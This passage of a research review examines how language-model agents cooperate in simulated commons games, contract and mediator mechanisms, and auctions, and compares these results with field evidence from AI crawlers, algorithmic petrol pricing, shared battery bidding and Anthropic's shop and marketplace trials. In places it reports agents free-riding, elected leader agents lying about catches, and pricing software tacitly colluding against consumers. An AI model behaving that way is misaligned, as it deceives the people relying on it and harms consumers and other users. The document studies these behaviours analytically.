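If all seven agents are in one group, a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so an agent that contributes nothing is about 15 tokens better off. The other six could cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment. To make contributing worthwhile through rewards alone, they would have to give more than 15 tokens in total.

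| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices to contribute 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

People relied mostly on punishment, while every model preferred rewards. Llama's groups still matched human contributions, but they never faced a determined free-rider, and it isn't clear that rewards would have stopped one.

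The models that free-rode, o1-mini above all, were trained to reason before answering. They often explained that contributing nothing would maximize their own payoff. However, o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode, and two of the reasoning models had only one run each. All of these models date from early 2025 or before. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, newer models defected almost every time whether or not they reasoned first, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. Reasoning may have mattered less there because the prompt told the models to pursue their own points, whereas *Corrupted by Reasoning* set no goal, so each model had to infer one.

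### Elected leaders

A group can also have one member propose limits. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to the GovSim fishery. In the main version, eight agents fish for up to six cycles. Four are candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. Before each harvest, the candidates write agendas and the other four agents vote. The winner's agenda guides the group but is not binding. Only the winner sees the true catches, which it then reports to the rest, so it can lie about them.

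Across three models, groups with elections harvested 55% more in total than groups without leaders, and their fish stock lasted more than twice as long. The voters usually chose candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes at all. These are the results for GPT-4o when the prompt encouraged honesty:

| | Average cycles survived, out of 6 | Total harvest | Equality of harvests (1 = equal) |
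|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 1.9 | 118 | 0.76 |
| Elected leader | 4.5 | 179 | 0.79 |
| Permanent group-minded leader | 5.8 | 221 | 0.97 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 1.1 | 101 | 0.78 |

A good permanent leader did better than elections, and a bad one did worse than having no leader. Voting seems to help mostly by removing bad leaders, which matters when nobody knows beforehand which agents would lead well.

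The comparison with leaderless groups probably overstates the effect of leadership. Those groups consisted entirely of neutral agents, whereas half the members of an elected group had personalities. The altruists among them caught far less than their share, so some of the fish survived because of the group's makeup. Lying could also undo the benefit of leadership. When three of the four candidates were self-interested and the prompt allowed deception, GPT-4o's groups lasted 1.8 cycles, compared with 3.9 under the honest prompt.

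### Laws that agents write themselves

Ostrom's communities could change their own rules and enforce them. Rehm gave that power to the five agents in his fishery. The agents write laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters how it would play out there. The proposal becomes law if a majority votes for it. A law can cap catches, impose fines, move fish between members and a common treasury, or expel a member.

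When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of runs that reached the end without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. Chance alone would produce such a gap about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after allowing for the six comparisons Rehm made, so the benefit is likely but not certain. When supply barely met need, 5% of runs ended without starvation, with or without laws. When the lake could not feed all five, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

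The agents thought of laws that might have saved the harshest runs, but voted them down. Across the main runs, catch limits passed 35% of the time, while expulsions whose preview named the victim passed 1.6% of the time. To find out why, Rehm put variants of one expulsion law to a vote. It passed in 8% of ballots when the preview named the member who would be expelled, and in 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes, so most understood that the law would expel someone.

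Two changes helped in the harshest setting. Letting the agents reason at length raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. It also made them more willing to reduce the group's membership, which happened in all eleven successful runs. Starting the treasury with 100 fish produced the same success rate, but the reserve made removing members unnecessary, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five.

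Reasoning therefore improved cooperation in Rehm's fishery, although it had reduced it in the public goods game. Reasoning may make a model better at pursuing whatever it treats as its goal. Free-riding served that goal for o1-mini, but an agent in the fishery needed the fish stock to last in order to survive.

### Contracts, mediators and programs that read each other

Fearon's rivals went to war partly because nothing could enforce their promises. An enforceable contract removes that obstacle by changing the payoffs. Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here accept a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2.5. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If the other cooperates, defecting yields 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. If the other defects, cooperating yields 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than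 the 1 from defecting.

A mediator works without payments. It is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan it has published. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan can be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent never does worse by delegating. If the other agent also delegates, each gets 3. If not, the mediator defects, which is the best reply to whatever the other agent does.

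Tewolde and colleagues had the agents draft contracts and mediators and choose among them by vote. They also simulated what happens if users keep switching to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not tested |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
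| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The margins of error for repeated play and mediators overlap, so their order could be due to chance, but contracts' lead over repeated play is clearer. Switching had the opposite effect from that in Willis and colleagues' large groups. Here only two or three agents played at a time, and defectors had little to gain under the mechanisms, so the models that lost users were mostly the ones that played badly. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate even when delegating was plainly better.

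Agents can write contracts that fail to keep cooperation stable. In a game where one player invests and the other decides whether to share the proceeds, five of the six models wrote contracts that made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time. Contracts also need an enforcer and a means of payment. If every agent expects the others to reject the contract and defect, none of them gains by accepting it alone.

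A one-sided promise doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since an agent whose partner is bound to cooperate still does better by defecting. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes a way for trained agents to bind themselves jointly. Each agent announces what it will do, then decides whether to commit, and their announced actions become binding only if all of them commit. Agents that learned under these rules earned more than independent learners and agents that learned with payments or a mediator.

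Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a more radical form of commitment in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, that player faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This makes cooperation an equilibrium in a single round, without any punishment afterwards.

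Requiring the programs to be identical is a weakness, because one extra space would make two equally cooperative programs defect against each other. A later design by Caspar Oesterheld avoids this by looking at behaviour. The program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and makes the same move. Language models raise a further difficulty, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of numerical weights. The short strategies that Willis and colleagues' models wrote as code would be better suited to this kind of inspection. Tewolde and colleagues mention games between programs that read each other as a subject for later work.

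### Auctions and budgets

When only one agent can have the resource, a second-price auction can determine which one gets it. Every agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If three agents value an hour on a machine at $60, $45 and $20 and bid those amounts, the first gets the hour for $45.

Honest bidding is the best strategy here whatever the others do, because an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If the first agent bid $70 instead of $60, the result would change only when the highest rival bid was between $60 and $70, and the agent would then pay more than the hour was worth to it. If it bid $50, the result would change only when the highest rival bid was between $50 and $60, and it would miss an hour it could have bought at a profit.

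When budgets are unequal, the agent that values a resource most may not get it. If the agent that values the hour at $60 has only $30, the hour goes to the one that values it at $45, even under a second-price rule. *ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) simulated an extreme case in which five GPT-4 agents with unequal incomes bid every day for water they needed to stay alive. Together they needed 50 units a day, and in the scarcest setting the supply was between 10 and 20. The highest bidders were served first. The two poorest agents each survived in only one run out of ten, even though they needed the least water and the rules favoured small users in a tie.

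*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their AI agents would use to bid for computing power, data or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" for such an auction was that nobody should end up preferring another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Agents could also sell concessions to each other. If two assistants want the same holiday room, one could give it up for a payment in the currency and spend that on something its user cares about more.

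Even with equal budgets, more capable agents may bid more effectively, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Being able to save currency adds to this advantage. A unit spent today can't be spent tomorrow, so an agent has to estimate future prices before it knows what to bid, and reporting today's value honestly is no longer enough. The proposal also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to act for them.

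Even with enough money, agents can misjudge what they are buying. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports auction experiments with goods that are worth the same to every bidder but whose exact value nobody knows. The winner of such an auction is usually the bidder who overestimated the value most. ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents bid too aggressively when their estimates were high and suffered from this "winner's curse", though less so once they saw past results. Against such opponents, the bids that equilibrium theory prescribes may no longer be best. This problem doesn't arise in a second-price auction when an agent knows what the good is worth to it, because bidding that amount is the best strategy even against reckless bidders.

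### Adaptation or habit

A mechanism that works by changing incentives has little effect on agents that ignore them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond to what is at stake. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept, with a probability known in advance. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff is 40 multiplied by the chance of escaping the catastrophe, so reaching the target is better for the group only if the risk is above 50%.

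In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive risk, in most cases close to 20. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although doing so helped nobody.

The standard prompt may have encouraged this, because it said the group "must" reach the target and never stated the player's own goal. So Huynh and colleagues also tried neutral wording and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

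| Average contribution per player | No risk, standard prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Once the goal was stated, most models stopped contributing when there was no risk, but only Luna clearly distinguished a low risk from a high one. Strong risk aversion could explain why Haiku and Gemini paid 20 units to avoid a 10% risk, but not why models contributed after the outcome was certain. Playing with five programmed partners that always gave 4 units, Grok contributed another 16 on average after the target was guaranteed. The prompt didn't show the running total, so addition errors may partly explain this.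 When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which choice paid more, Haiku, Gemini and Luna usually identified it, but their contributions hardly reflected this.

These results are consistent with Tewolde and colleagues' if models respond more to the kind of game than to its exact numbers. When given a goal, the models in *CoopEval* went from almost always defecting to cooperating once a contract or mediator was available, and they mostly justified this as being in their own interest. Neither study found that models responded much when only a probability changed. An operator can therefore expect adding an enforceable contract to have more effect than raising the stakes by 20%.

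Habitual cooperation is also fragile when different models play together. Groups of Gemini agents reached the target every time, but they contributed exactly the required amount, which left no margin. Qwen tended to give nothing in the last round. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Haiku or Grok agents could still reach the target with a Qwen agent because they habitually contributed more than their share.

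## Do the simulations predict what deployed agents do?

Most of the evidence so far comes from equations and from games whose rules a researcher wrote. There is less field evidence, and much of it concerns software far simpler than a language-model agent. It comes from overloaded websites, prices in real markets, and a few small trials in which agents traded real goods. None of these cases involves agents attacking each other.

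### Crawlers and small websites

A crawler is a program that moves from page to page on the web and downloads what it finds. AI companies send crawlers to collect training data, and AI search tools also fetch pages on demand. All visitors to a web server share its capacity, and the companies that send crawlers don't coordinate their visits.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published a detailed early account in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025). It reported that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting material for AI models. This left less capacity for sudden surges in human traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and some of Wikimedia's connections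 filled up for about an hour.

Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, so a nearby data centre can keep copies of them. Bots also read pages that hardly anyone visits, which have to come from the core data centre. On these figures, a bot's page view was roughly three times as likely as a person's to need the core data centre. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites a controlled test with a similar result. A server had no stored copy ready twice as often when AI traffic reached 25% of requests.

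Smaller sites have less capacity to spare. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that bots, mostly AI crawlers, made up 80% to 95% of traffic to the website of the Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, which publishes data on local water quality. This was enough to slow the site for human visitors. Rate limits didn't solve the problem, because the bots together overloaded the server even though each stayed within its limit. *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots* (Girdwood, 2026) describes the same problem at a small site about tabletop games.

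PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) gives one owner's figures for a donor database with 1.5 million pages. Bots loaded 214 pages for every page a person loaded, and on one day the site received 3.6 million bot requests. Amazon's AI search crawler alone was reading 117,000 pages a day, enough to cover the whole site in 13 days, but it had never sent the site a visitor.

Surveys suggest that such cases are common. Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* surveyed museums, libraries and archives in April 2025. Of the 43 that replied, 39 had seen traffic rise, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) found that over 90% of 66 research repositories had problems with aggressive bots. Institutions with bot trouble were probably more likely to answer, as Weinberg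 acknowledges, so the true shares may be lower.

The simulations of overload predict crowding, but they leave out the harm that crawlers do to others. People who go to Arthur's bar on a crowded night have a bad evening, so they learn to stay away. A crawler that meets a slow server can come back later, while the site's owner and human readers bear most of the harm. Its operator therefore has little reason to learn restraint. Some overloads also come from one party rather than many independent ones. Weinberg quotes a 2024 warning that a single harvester had sent simultaneous requests from over 200 addresses. An assistant that shares a rate limit with others is closer to the simulations, because some of its own requests fail.

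Website owners have mostly responded with rules and blocks. Many use a file called robots.txt to list pages they want crawlers to avoid, but Weinberg found that this didn't prevent overloads. Wikimedia asks anyone downloading media files to use at most two connections at once. A Wikipedia editor objected that the foundation hadn't offered a bulk download of those files for over a decade, so there was no considerate way to get them all. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material already available in bulk, so offering a bulk download would probably solve only part of the problem.

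### What pricing software did to margins

Simulations of pricing algorithms came before the field evidence. In 2020 and 2021, two teams of economists showed that simple learning programs, given only the results of their own past prices, could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) then looked for this effect at German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing software became widely available in 2017.

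The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. According to Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), a station counted as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017. Because adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt.

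Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. The 28% increase mentioned earlier applies only where two stations competed and both adopted. In markets with two or three stations, Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40% if all of them adopted, and Assad and colleagues found no increase if only some did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should have raised margins at isolated stations too.

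The stations' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Immediate matching removes most of the gain from undercutting, much as the threat of later defection does in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that margins took a couple of years to rise, about as long as people have taken to learn to collude.

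This is the best match between a simulation and field data among the cases here, but nobody outside the companies saw the software's rules, and the researchers couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same product. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that the simulations almost always give every firm the same algorithm and usually include only two firms. The size of the threat in other markets is still disputed, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

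### Rivals that share a bidding program

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies large batteries in Australia and has the information about software providers that the petrol study lacked. Battery owners set general goals, and software from an outside provider submits bids to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic together run two thirds of the battery capacity whose provider is known.

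Eschenbaum looked at moments when a battery held back power by asking more than the market price, and recalculated the market as if the battery had offered that power at the market price. In many cases the battery's owner would have earned more. Holding back made sense if the software also counted the profits of other batteries it was running, because extra supply would have lowered the price they received.

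A parameter measures how much weight the bids give to those other profits, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the owner's own). During the evening peak, the estimate was close to 1 when one provider ran roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market level. Below 30% there was no sign of the effect, and above 70% too few separately owned batteries remained to test it. Eschenbaum also built 500 comparison groups from batteries on different software, and none explained the bids as well.

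He estimates that this costs consumers about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids stay the same. The test can't show how the software came to bid this way, but it is evidence that the software can matter as much as ownership. A simulation that gave each owner an independently trained agent would not have shown this effect.

### A shop run by an agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a language model, called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people handled the physical work. The first version's prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, instructed the agent to generate profits and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It still lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

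The second phase used newer Claude models and better tools. The agent could see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic instructed it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks requiring procedures like this was among the most useful changes. But it changed many things during the trial, and customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the separate effects are hard to measure.

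One addition was a second agent that acted as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after its introduction, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

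The shop was most vulnerable to customers who argued, invented stories and asked for favours, and simulated economies usually have no such customers. In Regmi and colleagues' town, owners almost never changed a price, whereas Claudius at first changed prices too readily when someone asked. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made the agents behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

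### A market for employees' belongings

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget and let a Claude agent buy and sell for them for a week. Before trading began, each person told Claude what they wanted to buy or sell and how it should negotiate, and they couldn't step in afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then handed over the goods, including a snowboard that went to an employee who already owned an identical one.

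Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the deals from only one. In that version, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The evidence about unequal agents therefore comes mainly from deals that were never carried out, although they involved real belongings and participants didn't know which version was real.

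For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or 13% and 12% of the average price of about $20. In the laboratory negotiations, weaker buyers also paid more, but only 1% to 2% more. People who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better once Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices. Vaccaro and colleagues' far larger experiment did find effects of negotiating style, so Project Deal may have been too small to detect them.

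People hardly noticed which model they had. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. If real users can't tell which agents do better, successful agents and selfish ones may both spread more slowly than in models of copying such as the one by Willis and colleagues.

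### Do simulated agents have anything at stake?

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) questions whether language models in simulations respond to incentives as interested parties would. The three Amazon researchers placed 540 agents, 180 on each of three models, in groups of four. Over eight rounds, each agent requested between 0 and 36 units from a shared store of materials.

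In one condition, the prompt described the benefit of getting materials, but nothing carried over to later rounds. In another, nothing carried over and the prompt didn't mention the benefit. In the third, each agent started with a reserve of 50, added whatever it requested and lost 20 per round. An agent whose reserve reached zero was permanently eliminated. The losses totaled 160 over eight rounds, so an agent had to request an average of at least (160 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per round to last all eight rounds.

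Afterwards, the surviving agents stated how much they would take at each of ten levels of use by the others. Downes and colleagues classed an agent as cooperative if it would take less when others took more, and as a free-rider if it would always take the maximum.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, nothing carried over | 92% | 100% | 95% |
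| Cooperative, survival at stake | 96% | 100% | 51% |
| Free-riders, any condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ran out of reserves, survival at stake | 22% | 25% | 32% |

In a well-known experiment with people, which used a different game, about 30% were free-riders. The 47 agents that ran out of reserves couldn't state a plan, so the finding of no free-riders is based on 493 answers. Those 47 had requested the least, so it's unlikely that many of them were free-riders.

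Downes and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict text learns to describe social life without having anything at stake in it. When given a story about a shared resource, they say, it follows the cooperative script even when its own reserve is running out. They cite research on one open model that had a stronger tendency to cooperate before it was trained as an assistant. If the same is true of other models, assistant training can't be the source of the tendency.

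The experiment is a poor test of this idea. The prompt described a shared store that could collapse, but the program granted every request in full and always refilled an empty store to 30 units. One agent's request therefore couldn't hurt another, and there was nothing to free-ride on. The agents may have held back because they believed the description. But that doesn't excuse those that ran out, because by the experiment's own rules, the store would still have held 75 units at the end if all four had taken 13.75 units a round.

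Another possible explanation is mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing its most typical answer even when other answers are plausible. All agents in a condition had the same prompt, so the responses of 60 copies of one model may amount to little more than one response repeated 60 times. Giving the agents different backgrounds and preferences would test this. If free-riders then appeared without any change in the stakes, the earlier uniformity would be weak evidence about whether models can have interests. Downes and colleagues consider mode collapse the most plausible rival explanation and the least tested.

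Some results suggest that the agents did respond to incentives. When others took little, Llama agents said they would take 30 or more if nothing carried over, but only about 18 if survival was at stake. Nova's answers shifted in the same direction, while Claude's didn't change. But Claude agents raised their requests by 17.7 units in the last round when nothing carried over, and by only 6 when they had a reserve to maintain. A self-interested agent would also take more once it had no future to protect. Downes and colleagues instead interpret the increase as a script whose reason no longer applies, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also didn't separate the effect of the threat of removal from the effect of showing agents a balance and a target.

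Other experiments suggest that language models don't always follow a cooperative script. They respond to incentives, but unevenly. Several weaker models in GovSim took all the fish at once, and Tewolde and colleagues' agents nearly always defected when no mechanism discouraged it.

Downes and colleagues are mainly concerned with simulations of people. A population without free-riders is a poor model of human society, but it may be an accurate model of 500 copies of an assistant. To predict what deployed agents will do, a simulation needs the same models, tools and instructions that real owners will use, and the same kinds of people trying to exploit the agents, but the agents don't have to be human-like.

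### Making a simulation informative about deployment

Project Deal comes closest to this. The agents' owners had real belongings at stake and wrote their own wishes into the agents' instructions, and Anthropic ran each kind of market twice. But the owners were colleagues at one company, all the agents were Claude models, and nobody was short of anything they needed. A more demanding version would let owners choose among several companies' models, make them compete for something scarce, and let them change their instructions after a bad result. Real stakes matter partly because an owner who loses money may respond by telling the agent to bargain harder.

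Longer runs would give such responses time to appear, since petrol margins took far longer to rise than most simulated societies last. Simulated rounds can pass faster than real ones, but only if the agents get the feedback that real owners and customers would have given them in that time. Long runs also need repeating from the same starting point to show how much of each outcome was due to chance.

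Because a prompt can suggest the answer, researchers should also try several neutral wordings and make sure the prompt's rules match the program's. Scripted agents are an easy check on the results. When Downes and colleagues ran agents that always took the maximum, the store settled at 30 units, the same level as in Claude's groups. Without that comparison, the steady level could have been mistaken for a sign of coordination.
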